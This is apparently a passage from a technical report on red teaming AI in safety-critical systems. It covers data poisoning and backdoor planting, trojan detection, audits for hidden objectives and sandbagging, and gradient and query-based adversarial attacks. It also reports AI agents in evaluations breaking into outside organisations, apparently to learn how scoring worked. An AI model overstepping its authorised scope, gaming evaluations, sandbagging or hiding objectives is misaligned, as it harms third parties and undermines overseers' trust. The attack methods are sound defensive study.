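Starting tests early also has a political advantage. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework, and some managers would rather testers didn't find one. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team found that it could pause the sensors linked to a weather-prediction system. His managers ordered the team to stop, and the defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design.

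The red teams were also weak compared with the people they were testing. One government project pitted six junior red teamers against seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Regulation didn't always help. Testers of one government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether the system would produce them, which left out any harm not on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

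Giving red teamers full knowledge of a model makes any particular attack stronger, but it can narrow the range of attacks they think of. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults suggested by the training, which leads them into the existing defences and makes them less creative. A company that can afford it might use two teams, one with inside knowledge and one without.

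These interviews are only indirect evidence about cars, aircraft or medical devices. Ren and colleagues excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories, because their work concerned faulty cloth rather than harm to users. More than half of the participants had less than a year of experience, and all of them described disputes from their own side. But carmakers also have release dates and expensive late changes, so their testers probably feel the same pressure at times.

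### The case for a narrow test, and the charge of theatre

Many engineers prefer to keep red teaming narrow and repeatable, for good reasons. A detector that resists 95 of 100 fixed attacks before an update and 80 afterwards has become worse at resisting those attacks. But if a creative team finds three flaws one year and six the next, the system may have got worse or the team may have got better. Other people can also repeat a fixed test to check the result. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* calls for similar standards in research on attacking language models.

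The FAA's experience supports this view more than Dzakovic's account suggests. The agency could fine airlines for failing the field offices' tests because the screening companies knew the criteria in advance. An airline could reasonably have objected to a fine for failing a secret test that went beyond those criteria.

However, a fixed test becomes less useful as people prepare for it. Screeners who know that the fake bomb will be in plain view can learn to find it there and nowhere else. It seems best to search creatively for weaknesses and then turn each one into a fixed test. The FAA could have announced that, from a certain date, its standard test would use cluttered bags, and then fined the airlines that failed. Meanwhile, the Red Team could have looked for other weaknesses. The Inspector General recommended something close to this in 2002, when it advised the new agency to use covert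 test results to improve its local testing.

A more serious criticism is that red teaming can be done just for show. Feffer and colleagues (2024) ask in their title whether red teaming for generative AI is a "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" According to Ren and colleagues' summary, they argue that the lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards undermines the practice. A company can announce that it has red-teamed a product without disclosing who attacked it, for how long, with what access, or what changed as a result.

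Majumdar and colleagues accept much of this. They call red teaming performative unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. On this view the remedy is better follow-up, and Feffer and colleagues themselves ask for defined goals, realistic threat models and agreed steps for reporting and repair. Keeping written findings also helps, even if nobody acts on them at the time. Investigators used the FAA team's trip reports years later to establish what the agency had known.

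A weak red-team exercise can be worse than none if regulators or customers relax because they have heard about it. Making the test narrower doesn't solve this problem, since a narrow, repeatable test can still be weak, such as checking a chatbot against a list of banned words. A useful check is to ask, before the exercise begins, which results would delay the release. If none would, the exercise is for show, however good the testers are.

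### A braking system that passes every attack

A carmaker might buy a pedestrian detector like SMIRK's from a supplier and have a technical team spend three months attacking it with stickers, projected figures and cardboard that reflects radar. The team could accurately report that the car never braked without cause and never missed a pedestrian, without having seen the contract that allows the supplier to retrain the detector and send new versions straight to customers' cars.

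Six months later, the supplier retrains the detector because it has been missing construction workers. The new version finds them, but it also gives slightly higher confidence scores to everything else. The braking threshold stays at 0.448, which engineers chose for the old version. A roadside object that used to score 0.43 now scores 0.46, so the car may brake hard with nobody in front of it. No attacker caused this, but one who wanted to might find the supplier's training data easier to reach than the car.

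The report on the old detector is still correct, but it describes a model that the cars no longer run. If the supplier sends an update every month, the original test covers only one of the versions in use that year.

An organisational red team could have found the problem by reading the contract. It would have asked who may change the detector, who at the carmaker hears about a change, who can refuse it and whether a car can go back to the previous version. The answers might have led to a contract that requires the carmaker's approval, a check that each car runs an approved file and a repeat of the fixed attacks on every new version. These changes would require a few clauses at the design stage, but the carmaker would have to renegotiate to add them after signing.

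The organisational team couldn't have replaced the technical one, though, because it couldn't have learned from reading contracts whether a piece of cardboard can stop the car.

### What the law requires

Laws that mention adversarial testing mostly require the technical test. The clearest example is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing in order to identify and reduce those risks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. Article 55 doesn't cover a pedestrian detector, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

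Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures where appropriate against data poisoning and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or explicitly require anyone to attack the system, though it would be hard to demonstrate these properties without doing so. Article 9 does require testing, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance.

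These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as managing critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 15 applies directly to medical devices that need outside certification, but not to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws. Future rules under those laws need only take the Act's requirements into account.

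The United States has no general federal law that requires adversarial testing of AI. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that defined "AI red-teaming" and directed the government to collect test results from developers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Rules for particular industries go further, although they mainly address computer security:

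- **Medical devices:** American law requires makers of connected devices to provide reasonable assurance that they are secure. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration recommends penetration testing and asks for the testers' independence, scope, methods and results. The guidance isn't binding in itself.
- **Aviation:** the security standard DO-356A, known in Europe as ED-203A, calls for "refutation", in which testers try to disprove the claim that a system is secure.
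- **Road vehicles:** UN Regulation 155, which applies in the EU and many other countries but not in the United States, requires manufacturers to test a vehicle's security measures before approval. They must also show how they manage risks that come from suppliers.

The UN regulation comes closest to requiring red teaming as an organisational function, and it should prompt a carmaker to ask about a supplier's right to retrain the detector. But it requires a management process and doesn't give any group the right to challenge the people who run it.

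The airport case also shows the limits of a legal duty to test. Dzakovic quotes a 1996 law that required the FAA to carry out "periodic and unannounced inspections" of airport and airline security. The Red Team carried out many such tests, but the same weaknesses remained.

### Authorisation and scope

Whoever owns the target has to authorise the test. A carmaker can permit attacks on its own test cars, but it can't give permission for a supplier, a mobile phone network or the driver of the car behind. The FAA's Red Team needed approval from the host government to test abroad, and some countries refused. The test's scope sets out which systems the testers may touch, what they may do to them and when they must stop.

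Developers measure how well their AI models can break into computers by giving them practice targets. In 2026, models in several of these tests broke into outside organisations that the developers had no authority to include. Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In the same month, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated that incident and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

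Written limits are not enough for automated tests, because an automated tester may continue into someone else's network if that seems likely to improve its score, whereas a human tester who notices the problem can stop and make a phone call. Outside systems should be unreachable from the test network, and someone should check this before the test begins. The success criterion should give no credit for anything achieved outside the scope. A person must also watch the test, be able to stop it, and know whom to call if something gets out of the test network.

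Mistakes about scope can injure people when the target is safety-critical. Testers can use a closed track and a dummy to test whether cardboard triggers a car's brakes, but doing this on a public road could cause a crash involving people who never agreed to take part. Similarly, testers should attack a spare hospital device, not one that a patient depends on.

Rules for stopping a test are also easier to defend if they are set before the test begins. At San Juan in 1998, a Red Team member identified herself to an airline manager after finding a serious problem, and the team stopped testing. Dzakovic saw the order to stop as part of a cover-up. The Inspector General's office later explained that the team's 1994 operating document required both steps.

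## Testing the data and training stages for planted behaviour

Testers can attack an emergency braking system on a test track, but a real attacker may find it easier to tamper with the supplier's training images. Someone who can change the data, labels, software or finished model file can plant a behaviour that stays hidden until the car is on the road. Testers of the data and training stages make such changes themselves to see whether anyone notices, and they search finished models for behaviour that someone else may have planted.

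### Planting changes to see what the checks catch

Testers start by tracing where everything came from. Smith and colleagues follow the data's chain of custody from the sensor through processing and storage to the model, and look for weaknesses at each handover. For each batch of images, testers want to know who collected it, who could have changed it since, and whether the files still match what the collector delivered. They can check the last point with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash, but the check only works if someone recorded the hash while the data were still good.

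Large public data sets are hard to trace because many are just lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures afresh. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* how an attacker can buy an expired web domain and put her own pictures at the listed addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular data sets.

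Tracing shows where the data should have come from, but not whether the checks on them work. To measure that, testers can plant marked records in a copy of the training set. Suppose they add 200 images with wrong labels, keep the list secret and let the supplier's normal checks run. If the checks catch 150 of the 200, the catch rate is 75%. Suppose the same checks also find 30 wrong labels that nobody planted. The testers can then estimate how many there were originally:

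30 / 0.75 = 40

So about ten natural errors probably remain in the data. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. It assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. That is doubtful if the planted errors are traffic cones labelled as people and the natural ones are boxes drawn slightly too small. The planted set should therefore include subtle errors and consistent ones, such as labelling every construction worker as background. The testers must also delete the copy afterwards so that nobody trains a model on the planted errors.

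The same approach works for other parts of the pipeline:

| Part | What testers change in a copy | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Replace some files at the download address | Comparison with recorded hashes |
| Labels | Relabel one kind of pedestrian from a single account | Second labeller, or counts for each account |
| Third-party model | Offer an altered model under a nearly identical name | List of approved models with their hashes |
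| Software library | Substitute a version with a known security flaw | Scan of all libraries, including those that other libraries load |
| Configuration file | Change a threshold | Digital signature, or a self-test when the car starts |

Attackers have already used some of these routes. According to Reese and colleagues, researchers showed they could trick people into downloading a tampered language model by giving it a name similar to the real model's. Criminals have also uploaded malicious models to public repositories. These models run harmful code on the user's computer without needing a hidden trigger.

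The libraries that load and run models can also have flaws. *Red teaming artificial intelligence* describes a three-year project at the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, that looked for these flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs until it crashes or misbehaves. The researchers found vulnerabilities and exploited them to show the consequences. INL's project summary does not include a count, so the project shows that such flaws exist but not how common or serious they are. Most security research on machine learning still concentrates on data and weights.

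Changing a configuration file may be easier than poisoning the training data, which requires access before training and may not work. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, accepts a detection only if the detector's confidence is at least 0.448. Confidence never exceeds 1, so if an attacker changed that threshold to 1.1, the car would never brake for a pedestrian. The attacker would need write access to one file but no knowledge of machine learning. Every test of the model file would still pass, because the model would be unchanged. Testers should therefore try changing the configuration file first. A self-test with one easy picture of a pedestrian would catch a threshold of 1.1 but perhaps not 0.6, so the car should also compare its settings with a signed copy.

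### How a backdoor forms

Suppose a supplier has 10,000 training images, half showing a pedestrian and half an empty road. An attacker adds a small yellow square to 100 of the pedestrian images, 1% of the total, and changes their labels to "empty road".

A toy model shows what training does with these images. It looks at only two features: whether the image contains a person-like shape (P is 1 or 0) and whether it contains a yellow square (Q is 1 or 0). It adds them up with adjustable weights:

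score = b + u × P + v × Q

A positive score means "pedestrian" and a negative one means "empty road". The model turns the score into a probability of "pedestrian" with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The loss for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the image's label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

Suppose the model has so far learned mainly from the 9,900 honest images and has reached b = −5, u = 10 and v = 0. Empty roads then score −5 and pedestrians score +5, and the model is more than 99% confident in the right answer for each. The 100 poisoned images also score +5 but are labelled "empty road", so each has a loss of about 5, compared with about 0.007 for an honest image. The poisoned images contribute about 500 to the total loss that training minimises, and the honest images about 66, so the poisoned 1% of the data accounts for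 88% of the loss.

Training could reduce it by lowering u, but that would make the model worse on 4,900 clean pictures of pedestrians. Lowering v doesn't affect the model's performance on clean images, because none of them contains a yellow square. So v falls to about −10, and a pedestrian with a yellow square scores −5. The model has a backdoor, also called a trojan, and the square is its trigger.

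By the same arithmetic, accuracy on clean test data barely changes, because a clean image has no square, so Q is 0 and v has no effect on the score, however large v is. In a real network, many features share the same parameters, so planting a backdoor can slightly disturb other behaviour, but ordinary training corrects most of that.

If the supplier takes the test set from the same poisoned collection, the result is even more misleading. About 1% of the test images then carry the square and the false label. The backdoored toy model matches every label and scores 100%, while a model without the backdoor, which detects the pedestrians in those images, scores 99%. A supplier who kept whichever model scored higher would choose the backdoored one.

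Checking the images by hand is not very reliable either. An inspector who checks 100 of the 10,000 images at random has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no poisoned ones.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated the attack in *BadNets* (2017) on a network that recognises American road signs. The network worked normally on ordinary signs but classified more than 90% of stop signs carrying the trigger as speed-limit signs. In one test, the researchers put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign. The backdoor also partly survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, which matters to any company that builds on someone else's model.

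*Poison Frogs!* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, describes a later attack that needs no false labels. The attacker makes tiny changes to correctly labelled images so that the trained network misclassifies one particular target image. A labeller checking the changed images would find nothing wrong. Reese and colleagues also describe attacks in which the trigger is something already in the pictures, such as a red car. The attacker mislabels a few of the images that contain it but doesn't alter the pictures themselves, so a search for strange patches would not find the trigger.

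### How little poison is enough

Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. That would make large models safer, because an attacker could realistically control 1% of a small image set, but 1% of a large language model's training text would be billions of words. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

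Researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a made-up command word and then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever the command word appeared in a prompt. This included the largest model, which was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

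The harm in this experiment was mild, since gibberish is a nuisance and easy to spot. The study also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. It did not show whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model, or for a complicated behaviour planted during the main training run. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filtering by the developer.

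In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced some of the text in a widely used training collection with medical misinformation written by another language model. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 articles that cost about $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%. Clinicians judged the outputs without knowing which model had written them. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital comparing benchmark scores would not have detected the problem.

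The study measured what the models wrote, not whether a doctor or patient would have acted on it. The models were also much smaller than those now in use, and an increase of 4.8% is far smaller than the effect of a trigger that works nearly every time.

The two studies seem to disagree about scale. Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, assuming that the poisoned percentage of the data matters. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents could be enough at any size they tested. The results probably differ because clean data counteracts one attack but not the other. A made-up command word appears nowhere else, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it, just as no clean image in the toy example contains a yellow square. False claims about vaccines have to compete with accurate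 text about vaccines, and the amount of that text grows with the data set. If this is right, a larger data set offers some protection against false beliefs but very little against rare triggers.

Later training does not reliably remove planted behaviour. According to Reese and colleagues, another group poisoned 0.1% of a language model's early training data and found that three of the four behaviours they planted were still measurable after the usual training to make the model helpful and safe. For the simplest behaviour, making the model useless on command, poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough.

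### Two ways to find a trojan in a finished model

A carmaker that buys a detector often receives only the finished file, without the training data. It cannot test every possible trigger because there are too many. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, has 125 trillion possible three-token phrases. TrojAI, the research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, was designed for this situation. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started it in 2020. Most teams settled on one of two approaches.

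Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. For each possible output t, a program looks for the smallest patch that turns every image into t. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), an early version of the method, the program adjusts a mask m, which determines how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern p to put there. It minimises

average of L(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), t) + λ × (total size of m)

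The first term is small if the patched images produce output t. The second penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Making a clean model classify any sign as a speed-limit sign might take a patch covering a quarter of the picture. If one output needs only a tiny square while all the others need large patches, that output is suspicious and the square is probably close to the trigger.

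Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. It is slow because it needs a new search for every output. It also assumes that the trigger is fairly compact, unlike a filter over the whole image. Text is harder to search because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can't make a word slightly more like another word without a mathematical workaround.

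People may also fail to recognise the trigger that the program reconstructs. In a 2024 competition, researchers showed reconstructed images to 100 people and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. For one method, 92% of the participants recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a trigger based on wood grain, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Weight analysis examines a suspect model's parameters without running the model. The tester collects many models known to be clean or trojaned, calculates statistics from their parameters, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups. The order of the neurons in a network is arbitrary, so some methods sort the parameters first to make different networks comparable. The analysis is fast and works well on small models when the tester has plenty of similar models for comparison. In large models, the trojan changes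 too small a share of the parameters to stand out.

Testing a trained model cannot catch every planted backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody could find by querying the model with any realistic amount of computing. For some simple types of network, even full access to the parameters doesn't help to find it.

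### TrojAI's detection rates

The TrojAI testers produced 19,264 models for their test rounds, about half with trojans. The rounds covered image classification, object detection, text, game-playing agents, malware detection and, towards the end, language models with up to nine billion parameters. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the testers ran them on isolated computers against hidden models, so the teams could not inspect the models by hand.

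The main score was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Reese and colleagues give these averages for some of the rounds:

| Round | Detectors in the average | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Road-sign classification, September 2022 | 96 | 0.92 |
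| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | 120 | 0.95 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 10, all from one team | 0.90 |
| Malicious network traffic, March 2024 | 3, after a lower pass mark | 0.81 |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | 5, after a lower pass mark | 0.72 |

These figures make the detectors look better than they were, because each round's average excludes every detector that missed the pass mark. The normal pass mark included an AUC of 0.85, and in the last two rounds almost no detectors, if any, met it. Many entries also came from the same team and differed only slightly.

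To estimate how many trojans a detector will miss, a buyer needs its sensitivity, the share of trojaned models that it flags, rather than its AUC. Sensitivity can be calculated from the results of an April 2021 round on text classification, in which the eight qualifying detectors flagged about 85% of the trojaned models and cleared about 92% of the clean ones. Half the models in the test set had trojans, which are presumably much rarer in ordinary commerce. If a company checked 1,000 models of which 10 had trojans, such a detector would flag 8 or 9 of the 10 along with about 79 clean models, so only about one in ten flagged models would have a trojan.

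Sensitivity also varied widely between triggers, which the average doesn't show. In a May 2021 round, the detectors caught only 47% of the models with one type of word trigger. In a January 2022 round on text summaries, they caught 32% of the models with one type of phrase trigger. An attacker who knew this would choose the triggers that detectors often miss.

Detectors also did poorly on trojans unlike the ones they had trained on. The testers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021 on models from the other two. Most did well only on their own round. One group, which included researchers from Purdue University, produced detectors that transferred better with each round. Moving from images to text still required substantial new work.

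A less reliable trojan can also be harder to detect. For a 2024 language-model round, the testers accepted only trojans with an attack success rate above 95%, meaning that the trigger produced the planted behaviour in more than 95% of cases. The four best detectors separated the trojaned and clean models perfectly. When the testers tried the same detectors on models with less reliable trojans, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, less reliable trojans made little difference, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

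The perfect scores themselves rest on just 12 test models. If six of the 12 had trojans, a detector with a true sensitivity of only 61% would still have a 5% chance of catching all six:

0.61^6 ≈ 0.05

A buyer couldn't conclude much more than that the detector finds most trojans of this kind.

Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, probably because different methods miss different trojans. However, the size of the benefit varied when the testers tried the combinations on further hidden models. The researchers also ran TrojAI methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same methods missed many trojans in the test rounds.

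### Removing the trojan

In its last year, the programme tested ways of removing trojans so that expensive models flagged by a detector would not have to be thrown away. The results depended heavily on the method. In one image round, deleting suspicious parameters left the trigger working 24% of the time and reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 71%. The same method reduced accuracy to 51% in models that had never had a trojan, so treating every model as a precaution would have badly damaged the clean ones.

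A better method corrected the network's internal signals when they looked abnormal. It left the trigger working 7% of the time, with accuracy of 96% on trojaned models and 98% on clean ones. But the team had developed it using examples of known triggers from other trojaned models, which a buyer facing a new kind of attack wouldn't have. A 7% success rate may also be too high for a braking system, because an attacker allowed twenty passes, as in the previous sections, would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once if the passes were independent. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that nobody can be certain a treated model is clean.

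### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Unlike a trojan, which has a trigger, a planted tendency can affect a model's behaviour in many situations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find such a tendency. Language models learn partly from a reward model, an automated scorer that rates their answers during training. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted such scorers would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

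The researchers first had the model read invented documents about 52 supposed biases of these scorers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those biases and not to reveal this when asked. The model also exploited some biases it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general objective as well as a set of separate habits.

Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. Their techniques included searching the training data, trying unusual prompts and using tools that pick out concepts in the network's internal signals. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. One failure is weak evidence about the value of access, because that team may also have been less skilled or less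 lucky. The training data also contained the documents that had planted the objective, and a tendency that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

Anthropic later tried to automate the search. In July 2025 it reported that an AI agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the exercise to 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. The models did not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. Some tools gave good evidence when researchers tested them alone but did not help an AI investigator that had to decide how to use them. Developers therefore have to test the whole audit, including the investigator, to know whether it works.

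Investigators did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests of ability. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. A little extra training on the right answers restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

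### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these exercises rely on planting because testers then know how many flaws there are to find, which nobody knows with natural flaws. If testers plant 20 flaws and an audit finds 15, they can estimate its sensitivity at 75%. They need that estimate before they can conclude much from an audit that finds nothing.

The estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and the method of planting can greatly affect how easy they are to detect. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers used a simple statistical test on a language model's internal signals to detect when a known trojan was active. The average AUC was 0.998 when the training examples had put the planted response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. This choice mattered more than the length of the trigger, the amount of poison or anything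 else the researchers varied. *AuditBench* similarly found that behaviours learned from invented documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations.

Testers also tend to plant flaws that are unusually clear. TrojAI generally used models that did well on ordinary inputs and had reliable trojans, so that testers could tell whether a detector had found a trojan or just a badly trained network. Another 28,235 models failed to meet these standards or were surplus. Natural flaws can be weak and spread over many situations, and may have no trigger. People looking for a planted flaw also know that the exercise probably contains one, so they may search longer than an inspector who expects to find nothing.

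Some natural flaws resemble trojans. Reese and colleagues describe a model that learned to associate cows with grass because nearly every cow in its training pictures stood in a field. TrojAI's detectors often flagged clean models with shortcuts like this, and the programme counted those as false positives. A carmaker should still want to know about such flaws, because if a patch of a certain colour makes a car's vision system miss pedestrians, the car is dangerous whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

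Testers can get closer to natural flaws by planting omissions as well as triggers. For SMIRK, they could leave one type of pedestrian out of the training images and ask another team to find the gap. They would first have to check that the omission had made SMIRK worse at detecting that type, because the effect can vary. SMIRK missed one figure absent from its training images far more often than another that was also absent.

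## Attacking the inputs of a deployed model

An attacker can make a model fail by designing an input for it, without tampering with the training data or the model file. The attacker changes only what reaches the model, such as the pixels of an image, the markings on a road or the wording of a question. Testers do the same before release. With a neural network, they can calculate which change will do harm instead of guessing.

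### Following the gradient

During training, a program works out how to adjust each parameter so that the loss falls. The same calculation can show how to adjust each pixel of an image so that the loss rises. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per pixel that gives how steeply the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an attack that uses only the signs of these numbers:

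x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. The attack brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the loss. To get a particular wrong answer, a tester replaces y with that answer and subtracts the second term instead of adding it.

With numbers put in, the simple sum from the section on treating a model as an opponent shows how such shifts can overturn a decision. Suppose that it has 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.01 and outputs "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. For one image the total is 0.8. An attacker shifts every input by 0.1 in the harmful direction, which moves the total by

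0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.0

The total falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the pedestrian is gone.

The attack is harder if the attacker can change only 100 of the inputs, as with a sticker that covers a tenth of a sign. She then has to shift each one by more than 0.8, which is most of the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A small sticker therefore usually has to be bold, whereas a change spread over the whole image can be faint.

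Goodfellow and colleagues tried the one-step attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifts of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. GoogLeNet, a much larger image classifier, classified one photograph differently after shifts of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave so much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against this: networks behaved less linearly along the attack's direction than along a random one. The worked example explains how many small shifts can produce a large effect, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

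The bends also have a practical consequence. A direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so halfway, so testers usually take small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

The step size is α. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, Π moves it back to that limit. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.50 might go to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59. The next step would take it to 0.62, so Π sets it to 0.60. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

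Repeated steps can still end at a change that is the worst only among nearby changes. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other methods relying on the gradient would not find much worse changes. This is decent evidence for the networks they tried, but it doesn't rule out a rare and much worse change. It also doesn't apply to a model whose gradient is misleading, which is one reason some defences have looked strong and later failed.

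### When the tester can only send queries

Calculating a gradient requires access to the model's internals. A tester without that access can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. The simplest method is to change one input value at a time and measure how the output changes. A colour image 299 pixels square has about 268,000 values, so a single estimate would take hundreds of thousands of queries.

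Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. Their program generates a faint random pattern u, adds it to the image, subtracts it from the image, and sends both versions to the model. If the added version gets a higher probability for the wrong label that the attacker wants, the pattern points roughly the right way. Averaging over many patterns gives

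gradient ≈ average of [ P(x + σu) − P(x − σu) ] × u / (2σ)

where P is the probability of the wanted label and σ sets how faint the pattern is. The program then takes a PGD step with this estimate and starts again.

Some models return only their top label. For these, the program adds random noise to the image many times and counts how often the wanted label survives, which serves as a rough substitute for a probability. Ilyas and colleagues tested the variants on a standard image classifier, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each image and no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.05:

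| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

One commercial image service at the time charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with access to full probabilities and about $6,500 with access to labels alone. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes an attack slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Newer methods also appear to need far fewer queries; NIST gives a figure of fewer than 1,000.

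A carmaker's testers can feed altered images directly into the system on a workbench. At ten images a second, the rate of SMIRK's camera, 11,550 queries take about 19 minutes and 2.7 million take a little over three days, so even the slowest variant is practical for the testers, though hardly for someone at the roadside.

An attacker who can't send any queries can still build her attack against a similar model she has, because different models often make the same mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues note that such attacks don't always carry over, especially when the attacker needs one specific wrong answer.

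### Surviving distance, angle, light and printing

All these attacks assume that the altered pixels reach the model exactly as calculated, but on a road they don't. The sign grows as the car approaches, the angle and light change, and the printed colours are slightly off. A change of 0.007 per pixel would be lost in the camera's noise. The attacker also can't alter the background behind the sign.

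Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the variation into the calculation. Their program looks for one altered object x′ that works across many simulated views. It maximises

average over views t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each t is one way the camera might see the object, with its own distance, rotation, lighting and noise. The first term is high when the model gives the attacker's chosen label in that view. The second penalises visible differences d from the original object, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. At each step the program renders about 40 views, calculates which colour changes would raise the average objective across them, and adjusts the object's surface slightly.

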